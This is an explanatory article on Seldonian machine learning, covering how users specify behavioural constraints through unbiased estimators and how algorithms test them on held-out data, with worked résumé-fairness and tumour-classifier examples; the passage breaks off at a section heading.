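# Seldonian machine learning: specifying safety constraints through estimators and testing them on data

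## Why some harms cannot be written into a learning algorithm directly

Seldonian machine learning is an approach to designing learning algorithms in which the user names an unwanted behaviour and the algorithm limits the probability of returning a model that shows too much of it. A learning algorithm takes in data and returns a solution, written θ, such as the weights of a model or a policy for dosing insulin. A typical Seldonian algorithm chooses a solution using one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test gives enough evidence that the solution is acceptable, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

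*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019 by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, is the main statement of the framework. It addresses the difficulty that a user can often describe a harm exactly and still have no way to write that description into an ordinary learning algorithm. Its intended users know medicine or hiring well but may know little statistics, and it aims to move the work of keeping an algorithm within bounds from them to the algorithm's designer. It does not try to give machines human values, and it offers no protection against harms the user never thought to name.

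### The standard recipe

For most learning algorithms, the designer picks a feasible set Θ, which contains every solution the algorithm may consider, and an objective function f, which scores each solution. The goal is to find the θ in Θ with the highest f(θ). For example, to predict a number Y from a number X with a straight line, Θ is the set of all lines and f(θ) is the negative of the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values of Y across the whole population.

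Nobody can compute that average, because nobody has data on the whole population. The algorithm therefore maximises an estimate computed from m examples:

f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

With this recipe, the user can try to prevent harm by removing harmful solutions from Θ or by changing f so that they score badly. Suppose the solutions are neural networks that control a robot, and the user wants the robot never to injure anyone. To remove the dangerous networks from Θ, the user would have to know which weights lead to an injury, and no user knows that. A penalty for injuries in f is easier to write, but with limited data the algorithm may still return a suboptimal network that injures people.

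### A straight line that discriminates

The same difficulty arises in an example simple enough to solve by hand. Thomas and colleagues imagined an employer who predicts job applicants' aptitude from a single number that measures the quality of their résumé. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Aptitudes in group A follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1 and variance 1, written N(1,1), and aptitudes in group B follow N(−1,1). Each applicant's résumé score equals their aptitude plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, including their groups, but knows none of these distributions and will not know a new applicant's group.

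The harm to avoid is a line that rates one group too high and the other too low. The discrimination statistic d(θ) measures this harm as the average prediction error (prediction minus true aptitude) in group A minus the average prediction error in group B. A line can give group A higher predictions on average and still have d = 0, provided the difference in average predictions equals the true difference in average aptitude.

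They generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants and fitted each by least squares, the usual method of choosing the line with the smallest squared error. The mean value of d was −0.67, a large bias towards group B when most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. Least squares makes no reference to groups, but because the scores are noisy, it pulls every prediction towards the overall average, which lowers predictions for group A and raises them for group B. Résumé scores have a total variance of 3, of which 2 comes from aptitude and 1 from noise, so the best line is ŷ = (2/3)x. An average member of group A has a score and an aptitude of 1, but the line predicts 0.67, which is 1/3 too low. An average member of group B has a score and an aptitude of −1, and the line predicts −0.67, which is 1/3 too high. The difference between the two errors is −2/3.

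The gap appears even though the groups are equal in size and the records are accurate. More data would not remove it, because least squares approaches the line (2/3)x as the number of applicants grows without limit. Restricting the predictor to a straight line also contributes little to the gap. The supplement to the *Science* paper mistakenly describes (2/3)x as the best of all possible predictors, straight or curved, because its derivation treats the pooled aptitudes as one bell curve when they are a mixture of two. The best predictor is the curve x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2). Its discrimination statistic is about −0.65, so the conclusion still holds.

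Fitting a separate line to each group removes the gap, given enough data. But it requires knowing every new applicant's group, which résumés seldom state, and it works only if the user measures harm by plain average error, with no extra weight on large mistakes. It can also fail when there is little data. For a different pair of distributions, fitting separate lines to five applicants from each group gave an average d of 0.42.

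The résumé problem arises because accuracy conflicts with keeping d near zero. An algorithm that maximises accuracy alone will return the line with the smallest squared error, and d is not near zero for that line. Real data can show the same pattern. *AI Safety*, a website from the research group at UMass Amherst, describes three standard algorithms that predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from entrance exams. The average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to the disadvantage of women.

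### What each remedy requires the user to know

A **hard constraint** removes unacceptable solutions from the feasible set. If the employer tolerates a gap of at most ε, the safe set contains every line with |d(θ)| ≤ ε. For the distributions above, d(θ) is 2 × (slope − 1), and the intercept has no effect because it shifts both groups equally. With ε = 0.1, the safe lines are those with slopes between 0.95 and 1.05. The 2 in that formula is the distance between the groups' average aptitudes. If the averages were 2 and −2, the safe slopes would be between 0.975 and 1.025. Someone who does not know the population therefore cannot calculate the boundary of the safe set and can only estimate it from a sample. Hard constraints work when the user can state the forbidden region in advance, as engineers do when they design a controller that keeps a machine out of certain physical states.

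A **penalty**, or soft constraint, leaves the feasible set unchanged and subtracts λ|d(θ)| from the objective, where the weight λ sets how much the gap matters relative to squared error. The hard part is choosing λ. Thomas and colleagues tried a range of weights on 1,000 fresh training sets and read from the resulting plot that λ ≈ 4.9 was the smallest weight to bring the average gap under 0.1. An employer with one set of 1,000 résumés cannot make that plot. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), a longer early version of the work, considers a user whose guess for λ is off by a factor of two. According to that paper, a weight of 2.45 leaves the gap well above 0.1, and a weight of 9.8 sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily.

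The weight of 4.9 is doubtful. The caption of the preprint's plot gives 4.0, and solving the penalised objective exactly for the stated distributions gives 0.85. At 0.85, the squared error is 0.91, compared with 0.67 for ordinary least squares. Halving that weight leaves a gap of 0.38, and doubling it closes the gap completely but raises the error to 1.00. If researchers who know the whole distribution can arrive at such different weights, an employer who knows none of it is unlikely to guess a good one.

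For some problems, no penalty weight gives the right answer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example: minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is the point where sin(x) = ε. Replacing the constraint with a penalty c·sin(x) fails for every c. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the constraint, and when c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos(x) as large as possible. At c = 1 these two points tie, and neither is the right answer. This cannot happen when the objective and constraint are both convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but neural network training is rarely convex.

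Multiobjective methods avoid fixing λ at the start. They compute the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The user must then pick one point from the frontier, which amounts to choosing λ.

Some harms cannot be excluded with certainty, so a **chance constraint** limits their probability instead. It has the form Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where W stands for whatever the solution will meet in use, such as a robot's future surroundings, and g is above zero when harm results. Checking this for a given θ normally requires knowing the probability distribution of W. Researchers have relaxed that requirement, so some versions need only a family of distributions that contains the true one, and others need a source of fresh samples. Most of these assume convexity or a particular class of distributions, and Thomas and colleagues knew of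 none that could handle the résumé problem. Robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that do tolerably well in every possible environment, also tends to perform poorly unless the user can name a small set of environments that includes the real one.

The Seldonian approach depends on the preprint's distinction between how often a given robot controller injures people and how often a learning algorithm returns a controller that injures people too often. The first is a property of the controller, and the user may never learn it. The algorithm's designer can influence the second, and Seldonian algorithms limit that probability in a form the next section describes.

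### A tolerance in the units of the harm

The user of a Seldonian algorithm still has to choose a number, which in the résumé problem is the tolerance ε instead of the weight λ. ε is a difference in average prediction error, so an employer who understands the aptitude scale can say whether 0.1 is a lot. λ sets the rate at which squared error is traded against discrimination. The result of a given rate depends on how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in the gap, which the user cannot know before analysing the data. Choosing ε is still a judgement, perhaps a contested one, but it concerns how much harm is tolerable, which is the sort of question an employer or a regulator ought to answer.

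Ramirez and colleagues made the same point about deep learning in general. In one of their examples, the goal was to remove half of a neural network's parameters. Finding the right penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a method that works with the 50 per cent target directly can need only one. They also worried that penalties make accountability harder, because anyone can see that a limit has moved from 0.05 to 0.10, but a lower penalty weight looks like routine tuning. They conceded that penalties suit soft preferences, where no level separates acceptable from unacceptable, and the résumé example doesn't contradict this.

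Stating the constraint in the right units does not guarantee that the solution meets it. A line can have a gap of zero among the 1,000 applicants on file and a large gap among the applicants who come next. A heavier penalty does not fix this, and neither does a strict constraint if the algorithm checks it only on the training data. Statistical methods are needed to infer from the sample whether the constraint holds in the population.

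### The statistical ideas involved

Data are **independent and identically distributed** when every item comes from the same source and no item affects another. Repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn, noting its colour, putting it back and shaking the urn produces such data. If a file lists one applicant ten times, those rows are not independent, and they provide only as much evidence as one row.

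The **expected value** of a random quantity is its long-run average. For a roll of a fair die, it is 3.5. The statistic d(θ) is a difference between two expected values, so we can only estimate it from a finite set of résumés.

**Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the quantity it estimates. Suppose two models each cause harm in half of all cases, and a tester tries each once, scoring 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Either score alone is a crude estimate, but it is unbiased because its expected value is 0.5. If the tester reports only the lower score, the result is 0 in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and its expected value falls to 0.25. Choosing the model that looks safest and then reporting the score used to choose it understates the harm in the same way.

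A **confidence bound** is a number computed from data that lies on the correct side of the true value with a stated probability. Suppose a model causes no harm in 20 independent trials. If its true rate of harm were 14 per cent, the probability of this result would be just under 5 per cent (0.86 to the power of 20), so 14 per cent is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. After 300 harmless trials, the bound would be about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the procedure, which would give a bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty if repeated many times with new data.

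The **union bound**, also called Boole's inequality, limits how fast such errors accumulate. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, used it to warn against testing many candidates on the same data. If each test wrongly approves a bad candidate with probability δ, two tests can raise the chance of a wrong approval to 2δ, or 10 per cent when δ is 5 per cent. The limit holds even when the two errors are related. For k runs of an algorithm the general limit is min{1, kδ}, which Thomas (2017) gave in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* to correct a misprint in the 2015 paper. When δ is 5 per cent, the limit reaches 1 at twenty runs and no longer gives any guarantee.

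### Origin and name

This line of work began with the 2015 paper. Thomas was then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and both co-authors worked at Adobe Research, where one application was digital marketing. Their algorithm for improving decision policies let the user set a minimum performance level and a failure probability δ, and it returned either a new policy or "No Solution Found". Performance below that minimum was the only bad behaviour it could rule out. Thomas and a different group of co-authors extended the idea to harms chosen by the user. They first submitted the work to *Science* in November 2016, released a preprint in August 2017 that already used the name "Seldonian", and published the final version in November 2019. The name honours Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories who predicts the future of a galactic empire in terms of probabilities.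 Asimov also wrote the three laws of robotics, which are absolute commands. In the view of Thomas and colleagues, those laws failed in Seldon's universe because they did not allow for probability.

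## What a behavioural constraint promises

The standard recipe searches a feasible set for the best solution θ. Thomas and colleagues search over algorithms instead. They write the designer's goal as a Seldonian optimisation problem:

maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in a set A,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i from 1 to n.

Here D is the training data, and a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns when it runs on D. The objective f now scores whole algorithms, for example by the average accuracy of the solutions they return. The second line of the problem lists n behavioural constraints. Each has a constraint function gᵢ, which measures how much of one unwanted behaviour a solution produces, shifted so that any value above zero is unacceptable. In the résumé problem, g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε. Each constraint also has a failure probability δᵢ, the highest probability the user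 will accept that the algorithm returns a solution whose gᵢ is above zero.

The designer chooses f, the set A, what the data will contain, and the class of constraint functions that the algorithm can handle. The user then picks one g from that class and a value for δ, and does not need to know g(θ) for any solution. Before seeing the user's data or learning which g the user will pick, the designer must show that the constraint holds, so the argument has to work for every g in the class.

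Finding the algorithm with the highest f is generally intractable. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies its behavioural constraints. They ask only that it be designed to do well on f, so the guarantee does not cover accuracy.

The user also cannot expect a useful answer with δ set to zero, because a harmful solution can look harmless by chance in any finite sample. UMass Amherst explains on its website that an algorithm that had to be certain of avoiding harm could never act.

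### Why the constraint applies to the algorithm

Searching over solutions for the best θ with Pr(θ is acceptable) ≥ 1 − δ is equivalent to imposing the hard constraint of the previous section, because nothing in that expression is random. In the résumé problem with ε = 0.1, a line with slope 0.97 is acceptable and a line with slope 0.9 is not, whatever data the employer holds. For any fixed θ the probability is either 0 or 1, so the requirement permits exactly the acceptable solutions, and the user still doesn't know which ones they are.

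An alternative is to replace the probability with a degree of belief. The algorithm would consider every θ for which the degree of belief that it is acceptable, given the data, is at least 1 − δ, and return the best of them. Belief does depend on the data, so the requirement is no longer trivial. Thomas and colleagues objected mildly that the set of permitted solutions would change with every data set, although the designer's goal does not. Their serious objection was that such an algorithm could return unacceptable solutions most of the time.

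Suppose an algorithm uses a statistical test to judge whether a solution is acceptable, and the test wrongly approves any given unacceptable solution with probability at most δ. By the union bound, the probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution can be as large as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of solutions it considers, which is far more than 100 for most learning algorithms. If δ is 5 per cent and the test's errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 64 per cent for 20 unacceptable solutions and over 99 per cent for 100.

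Choosing the highest-scoring approved solution increases the risk of harm when harmful solutions tend to score well. In the résumé problem, the most accurate line is unacceptable, so an algorithm that wrongly approved it would probably return it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for decision policies, where picking the most aggressively optimised policy that still looks safe favours policies that happen to look safer in the data than they are.

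This objection applies to beliefs built from likelihoods or confidence bounds, the kinds Thomas and colleagues considered. It doesn't apply to a Bayesian who starts with a correct prior distribution over possible populations. If the posterior probability that a solution is acceptable is at least 95 per cent, the Bayesian will be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time on average across those populations, however the solution was chosen. But the employer would have to supply the prior, and the error rate could still be much higher than 5 per cent in the employer's actual population, which is where a behavioural constraint has to hold.

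The Seldonian formulation avoids both problems by constraining only the algorithm's output. Because D is random, the returned solution a(D) and its value g(a(D)) are random too. The probability that g(a(D)) exceeds zero is therefore well defined, and it already accounts for any errors the algorithm makes by searching through many solutions.

### One probability for patients, another for training sets

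A constraint can contain two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. The user might define

g(θ) = Pr(network θ calls a malignant tumour benign) − 0.001,

so that a network is acceptable if it misses at most 0.1 per cent of malignant tumours. Suppose the user also sets δ to 5 per cent.

If 1,000 hospitals each collected a training set from the same population of patients and ran the same algorithm, the constraint would ensure that, on average, at most 50 of them received a network that misses more than one malignant tumour in a thousand. The 0.1 per cent limits how often a particular network misses a tumour across patients, while the 5 per cent limits how often the algorithm returns a network that exceeds that rate across training sets.

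An acceptable network can still harm people. A network exactly at the 0.1 per cent limit would miss about ten of every 10,000 malignant tumours. Lowering δ would reduce the share of hospitals whose network is over the limit, but not the number of tumours missed by a network at the limit. To reduce that number, the user has to lower the limit.

Chance constraints, from the previous section, must also hold with "probability at least 1 − δ", but that probability is over the conditions a fixed solution will meet in use. A behavioural constraint can include a limit of that kind inside g, as the tumour example does, while its outer probability is over the data. Thomas and colleagues compare their guarantee to "probably approximately correct" learning, an older theory with the same two layers of probability. In that theory, an algorithm will probably (over the draw of the training set) return a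 solution that is approximately correct (on new cases).

The failure probability does not reflect how bad a failure is. A network that misses 0.11 per cent of malignant tumours and one that misses half of them each count as one failure. A user who is much more worried about the second can add another constraint, such as a miss rate of at most 1 per cent, with δ set to 0.1 per cent.

### Several constraints at once

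In the Seldonian optimisation problem, each constraint has its own probability guarantee. An algorithm with five constraints, each with δ at 5 per cent, may break each one in up to 5 per cent of runs. If the failures never coincide, it breaks at least one in up to 25 per cent of runs. The five separate 95 per cent guarantees therefore ensure only that all the constraints hold together in at least 75 per cent of runs.

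To get that stronger guarantee, the user can combine the constraints into one. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues do this for two constraint functions g′ and g″ by defining a new g that equals 0 if both are at most zero and 1 otherwise. Taking the larger of g′(θ) and g″(θ) has the same effect and keeps some information about how far a solution is from the limit. The user can also divide the allowed failure probability among the constraints, so that five constraints at 1 per cent each give at most a 5 per cent chance of any failure.

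Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, define safety using the joint version. They study companies that use data from past experiments to choose a policy, such as a rule for which customers receive text messages. The company wants to improve one outcome without damaging certain others, called guardrails. It sets a separate tolerance for each guardrail, such as a 2 per cent fall in one and no fall in another. The algorithm must ensure that, with probability at least 1 − α, no guardrail falls below its level under the existing policy by more than its tolerance. Here α plays the role of δ.

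Separate constraints are suitable when some harms are worse than others, because the user can demand stronger evidence about the worse ones. A joint constraint is better if any single violation would make the solution unusable.

### No Solution Found

Sometimes there is too little data to accept any solution. Suppose a hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that a network misses fewer than 0.1 per cent of malignant tumours. It tests the network on 500 malignant tumours, and the network detects them all. A network with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent would do equally well 61 per cent of the time. The hospital would need 2,995 malignant tumours without a miss to bring that probability below 5 per cent. With only 500, an algorithm that relies on this test has to reject every network, even one that never misses a tumour.

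The user's constraints may also be impossible to satisfy. UMass Amherst notes that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so an algorithm required to meet all of them may have no acceptable solution to return.

Seldonian algorithms deal with both cases by returning "No Solution Found", or NSF. Formally, Thomas and colleagues add NSF to the set of possible solutions and set g(NSF) ≤ 0 for every constraint, so that returning it never counts as a failure. (The 2017 preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would make every NSF a violation.)

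A Seldonian algorithm always exists, because an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF satisfies every behavioural constraint with certainty. Thomas and colleagues answer that a sensible f gives such an algorithm a low score, so designers should look for algorithms that return NSF less often. To judge whether a Seldonian algorithm is useful, readers therefore also need to know how often it returns a solution, and with how much data.

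Some designers prove more than the basic safety guarantee. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents ELF, a classification algorithm that limits long-term harm to disadvantaged groups. The paper proves that ELF returns an unfair solution with probability below the user's tolerance, and that, under mild assumptions and with enough data, it will return a fair solution if one exists. Under those assumptions, ELF will not keep returning NSF as the data grow when a fair solution exists. But a user with a fixed data set who gets NSF still cannot tell whether the data are too few or the constraints are impossible.

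NSF is useful only if the user has something acceptable to fall back on. Thomas and colleagues had in mind applications where the user already has a mechanism for making decisions and wants the algorithm to improve it. If the algorithm returns NSF, the user keeps the existing mechanism. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit applications where the user has to make some other decision instead.

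The condition g(NSF) ≤ 0 is a convention and does not make the fallback safe. If a hospital's doctors currently miss 1 per cent of malignant tumours, ten times the limit the hospital set for the network, an NSF leaves that rate in place, and the run still counts as a success under the formula. This problem does not arise when the constraint is relative to the existing mechanism. In Thomas and colleagues' diabetes application, the new insulin policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than it is under the patient's current policy. The current policy meets that condition by definition, although it may be a poor policy.

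### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

To satisfy a behavioural constraint, an algorithm needs a confidence bound on g, and the strength of the guarantee depends on which bound it uses. Some bounds hold for any distribution under minor conditions that the user can check. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires only that the measurements be independent and lie within a known range. An algorithm that uses such bounds correctly is Seldonian.

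These bounds can be very cautious. For 1,000 measurements between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, Hoeffding's upper bound at 95 per cent confidence lies 0.039 above the sample average. The bound from Student's t-test, which assumes the average is normally distributed, lies only 0.005 above it. For some problems, every Seldonian algorithm might need an impractical amount of data.

Thomas and colleagues therefore define a second class, quasi-Seldonian algorithms, which use approximate bounds from methods such as the t-test or the bootstrap (which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data). These bounds rely on assumptions that are reasonable but false. For example, the average of many measurements is usually close to normally distributed, but seldom exactly so. Thomas and colleagues point out that medical researchers rely on the same approximations in high-risk work. The UMass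 tutorial uses the milder phrase "possibly false" for the assumptions, and teaches readers to build quasi-Seldonian algorithms because they tend to need less data.

The approximation will often matter little for average prediction errors across thousands of students, but it matters much more in the tumour example. If a network misses none of the malignant tumours in a sample, the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly zero, however small the sample, because the data have no variation. A network that misses 1 per cent of malignant tumours has a 37 per cent chance of missing none in a sample of 100, so an algorithm that used the t-test would approve it 37 per cent of the time, with δ nominally at 5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality is too cautious here and would require about 1.5 million malignant tumours without a miss. The calculation that gave 2,995 is exact for yes-or-no outcomes, so an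 algorithm that used it would still be Seldonian. A designer who picks a bound suited to the data can sometimes avoid the approximation without needing as much data as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state the false assumptions an algorithm relies on, because users may not know them, and to aim for a failure rate that stays at or near δ on most problems. They also warn against narrowing an algorithm's stated scope to call it Seldonian instead of improving it. For example, a designer could declare that an algorithm using the t-test is Seldonian but applies only where averages are exactly normal. The claim would be true, but almost none of the problems on which people would use the algorithm meet that condition.

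Cho and colleagues make a similar distinction between a form of safety that must hold at every sample size and a weaker form that must hold only in the limit as the sample size approaches infinity. They offer an algorithm for each, and argue that methods with guarantees at every sample size are often too conservative in practice. A guarantee in the limit does not establish the error rate for the sample a company has.

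### How far to trust a returned solution

A behavioural constraint with δ at 5 per cent requires that the algorithm return an unacceptable solution in at most 5 per cent of all runs, including those that return no solution. Among only the runs that return a solution, the unacceptable share can be much higher. The constraint therefore does not guarantee that a returned solution has at least a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable.

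Suppose an algorithm picks one candidate solution per run and tests it. 90 per cent of its candidates are unacceptable, and these pass the test 5 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent are acceptable and pass half the time.

| In 1,000 runs | Returned | No Solution Found | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unacceptable candidate | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Acceptable candidate | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

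The algorithm returns an unacceptable solution in 45 of 1,000 runs, or 4.5 per cent, so it satisfies the constraint. But it returns only 95 solutions in total, so 47 per cent of the solutions it returns are unacceptable.

The general limit follows from dividing by the probability of returning a solution:

Pr(unacceptable, given that a solution was returned) ≤ δ / Pr(a solution is returned).

In the example this gives 5/9.5, or 53 per cent. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a paper on certifying programs that check the reasoning of language models, shows that in the extreme case, a procedure that issues certificates with probability δ or less can meet the guarantee even if every certificate is wrong. For example, a procedure that ignores the data and approves at random 5 per cent of the time meets a 5 per cent limit even if everything it approves is unacceptable.

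Haroon and Fleming (2026) give the same warning about their own method in *Certified Safety Curation*. The method selects recorded runs of a robot as training data and tries to certify that few of them are unsafe. They note that when certification is rare, the chance of a violation among certified selections can exceed δ. This could realistically happen, since their results list only four of fifteen benchmark tasks as certified. On the others, the method returns a cautious selection labelled as uncertified, which the guarantee does not cover.

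The figure of 47 per cent is close to a worst case for these proportions, because it assumes that every unacceptable candidate passes as often as the constraint allows. Usually only candidates just over the limit pass that often. In the test that requires 2,995 malignant tumours without a miss, a network with a miss rate barely above 0.1 per cent passes about 5 per cent of the time, one with a miss rate of 0.2 per cent passes 0.25 per cent of the time, and a good network with a miss rate of 0.02 per cent passes 55 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of candidates had a miss rate of 0.2 per cent and the rest had a miss rate of 0.02 per cent, about 4 per cent of the returned networks would be unacceptable.

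Better candidates also make a returned solution more likely to be acceptable. If the proportions in the table were reversed, with 90 per cent of candidates acceptable and the pass rates unchanged, only about 1 per cent of returned solutions would be unacceptable. But a user who runs the algorithm once does not know what share of its candidates are acceptable, and the framework does not require an estimate. Without that share, the user cannot convert δ into the probability that the returned solution is unacceptable. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on restoring industrial images, makes the same point about its own guarantee, which describes repeated sampling and does not give the probability that a particular returned image is safe.

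The behavioural constraint is still the right quantity for someone deciding whether to run the algorithm. If the fallback is acceptable, whatever is in use afterwards, whether a new solution or the old mechanism, is unacceptable with probability at most δ. Prinster and colleagues summarise the Seldonian guarantee as a high-probability statement about the deployed policy, in contrast to their own guarantee about average risk. That summary is accurate if the deployed policy includes the fallback after an NSF. In the example, an inspector who examined only newly adopted solutions would find nearly half of them over the limit, even though the algorithm had at most a 5 per cent chance of returning an unacceptable solution.

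## Specifying a constraint with an unbiased estimator

A behavioural constraint needs a function g, but in most applications nobody can compute g(θ) for even one solution θ. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask the user for a way to measure the behaviour from data and define g in terms of that measurement.

### An estimator in place of g

The user supplies a constraint estimator, ĝ(θ, D). Given a solution θ and a data set D, it returns a list of numbers ĝ₁, ĝ₂ and so on. The numbers are independent of one another and share the same expected value, and g is defined as that value:

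g(θ) = E[ĝ₁(θ, D)]

The hospital wants a network that misses at most 0.1 per cent of malignant tumours. For each malignant tumour in the data, ĝ can return 1 − 0.001 if the network calls it benign and 0 − 0.001 if it does not. If the network misses a share q of all malignant tumours, each number has an expected value of q − 0.001, which is the g of the previous section. The hospital can write this rule without knowing q for any network.

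The estimator returns a list because a single number would not show how reliable it is. The average of the list estimates g(θ), and its spread shows how far above that average the true value could plausibly be.

The expected value in the definition is an average over fresh data, with θ held fixed. If an algorithm picks θ because its estimates on D look good, those estimates will tend to be too low, as they were for the tester in the first section who reported only the lower of two scores. The formal version of the definition therefore uses a second data set, D′, which plays no part in choosing θ.

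Because g is defined as the expected value of ĝ, ĝ is always an unbiased estimator of g. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the framework to language models, includes this step in its safety proof and justifies it "by the definition of g". The step is valid, but it does not show that g measures the harm the user had in mind. The estimator ĝ can be badly biased relative to that harm, and the algorithm cannot detect this bias.

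### Comparing two groups in pairs

To estimate the discrimination statistic d(θ) in the résumé problem, Thomas and colleagues take one past applicant from each group and subtract one prediction error from the other:

Zᵢ = (θ(xᵢᴬ) − yᵢᴬ) − (θ(xᵢᴮ) − yᵢᴮ)

The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, so

E[Zᵢ] = E[error in group A] − E[error in group B] = d(θ).

Each pair therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gap. The two applicants do not have to be similar, and the employer does not have to know how scores or aptitudes are distributed.

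Suppose the employer uses the least-squares line (2/3)x. An applicant from group A has a score of 1.5 and an aptitude of 1.2, so the line predicts 1.0, an error of −0.2. An applicant from group B has a score of −0.9 and an aptitude of −1.5, so the line predicts −0.6, an error of +0.9. Subtracting the second error from the first gives Z = −1.1, while the true gap is −0.67. The standard deviation of Z in this population is 1.05, so a single pair is very weak evidence of the true gap. The average of 500 pairs has a standard error of about 0.05.

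Each applicant may appear in only one pair, or the estimates would not be independent. The number of pairs is therefore the size of the smaller group. With 500 applicants from each group the employer gets 500 pairs, but with 900 from one and 100 from the other there are only 100 pairs, and 800 records go unused. The pairing must also ignore how well the line did on each applicant. Thomas and colleagues match applicants in order, the first in one group with the first in the other, and so on.

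The user changes the definition of harm by changing ĝ. An employer who cares most about large mistakes can apply a weighting function to each error before subtracting. An employer who wants both groups to receive the same average prediction, whatever their aptitudes, can use θ(xᵢᴬ) − θ(xᵢᴮ).

In the résumé problem, an employer cannot achieve both kinds of fairness. For a line, the gap in average predictions is 2 × slope and the gap in average errors is 2 × (slope − 1). The two gaps always differ by 2, so they cannot both be within 0.1 of zero.

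### Turning an absolute value into two constraints

The employer wants |d(θ)| ≤ ε, so that neither group is favoured by more than ε. The obvious estimator, |Zᵢ| − ε, is badly biased. For example, a line with a slope of 1 has no gap, but its pair differences have a standard deviation of 1.41 and an average absolute size of 1.13, so the estimated gap would average 1.13 instead of zero.

Taking the absolute value after averaging reduces the bias but does not remove it. With 500 pairs, the absolute value of the average would still be about 0.05 for this line, half the tolerance when ε is 0.1. This method also produces one number instead of a list.

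Thomas and colleagues avoid the absolute value by requiring two things at once:

d(θ) − ε ≤ 0 and −d(θ) − ε ≤ 0.

The unbiased estimators are Zᵢ − ε and −Zᵢ − ε. Each constraint gets a failure probability of δ/2, which is 2.5 per cent when δ is 5 per cent. By the union bound, the chance that either fails is then at most δ.

This split is valid but more cautious than necessary. Suppose the algorithm tests one line, chosen without using the test data, and returns it only if it passes both tests. A line whose gap is above ε is returned only if the test of d(θ) − ε wrongly passes it, and a line whose gap is below −ε only if the other test does. Since no line's gap can be both above ε and below −ε, each test could use the full δ and the overall limit would still hold. With a t-test on many pairs, halving δ means the employer needs about 40 per cent more pairs for the same margin of error.

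### Labelling harmful outcomes

Writing an unbiased estimator takes some statistical skill, and many users can recognise a harm more easily than write a formula for it. The *Advanced Topics* page of UMass Amherst's tutorial describes an interface in which the user marks outcomes as undesirable (1) or not (0), and the algorithm builds the estimator ĝ from these marks.

Let l(x, y, ŷ) be the label for a case with features x and true value y when the system's output is ŷ, and let U be the event that the outcome is undesirable. To keep the rate of undesirable outcomes at or below a constant p, the algorithm uses

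ĝⱼ = l(xⱼ, yⱼ, θ(xⱼ)) − p.

The label equals 1 with probability Pr(U | θ) and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is Pr(U | θ). Therefore g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − p, which is at most zero exactly when this probability is at most p.

The user may instead want the new solution to cause harm no more often than the current one, θ_cur. The algorithm then subtracts the label that the current solution would receive on the same case:

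ĝⱼ = l(xⱼ, yⱼ, θ(xⱼ)) − l(xⱼ, yⱼ, θ_cur(xⱼ))

Taking expected values gives g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − Pr(U | θ_cur). The behavioural constraint becomes

Pr( Pr(U | a(D)) ≤ Pr(U | θ_cur) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

so the algorithm may return a solution that raises the rate of harm with probability at most δ.

Comparing the two solutions on the same cases saves data when their labels usually agree, because each agreement gives a difference of zero. Suppose both solutions cause harm in 5 per cent of cases and their labels agree in all but 2 per cent. The variance of the differences is then 0.02, compared with 0.095 if the user had labelled separate cases for each solution. But a new solution that is exactly as harmful as the old one will seldom pass a valid test, which requires evidence that the rate of harm has not gone up. In practice, the new solution has to be noticeably safer, or the user has to allow a small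 increase, for example by subtracting a further 0.01 from each difference.

The amount of labelling depends on the task. For a policy that makes a sequence of decisions, the user labels only what happened in the past, for example by marking the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low. Using those labels to judge a different policy takes another statistical method, which is explained in a later section. For classification, the user may have to label every decision the system could make in each case, so 1,000 job applications with the options "interview" and "reject" need 2,000 judgements. For regression, there are infinitely many possible predictions, so the user has to write a function to label them. An employer's function might return 1 whenever a prediction is more than one point below the applicant's true aptitude. UMass Amherst considers labelling least powerful for regression.

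### Labels that miss harms

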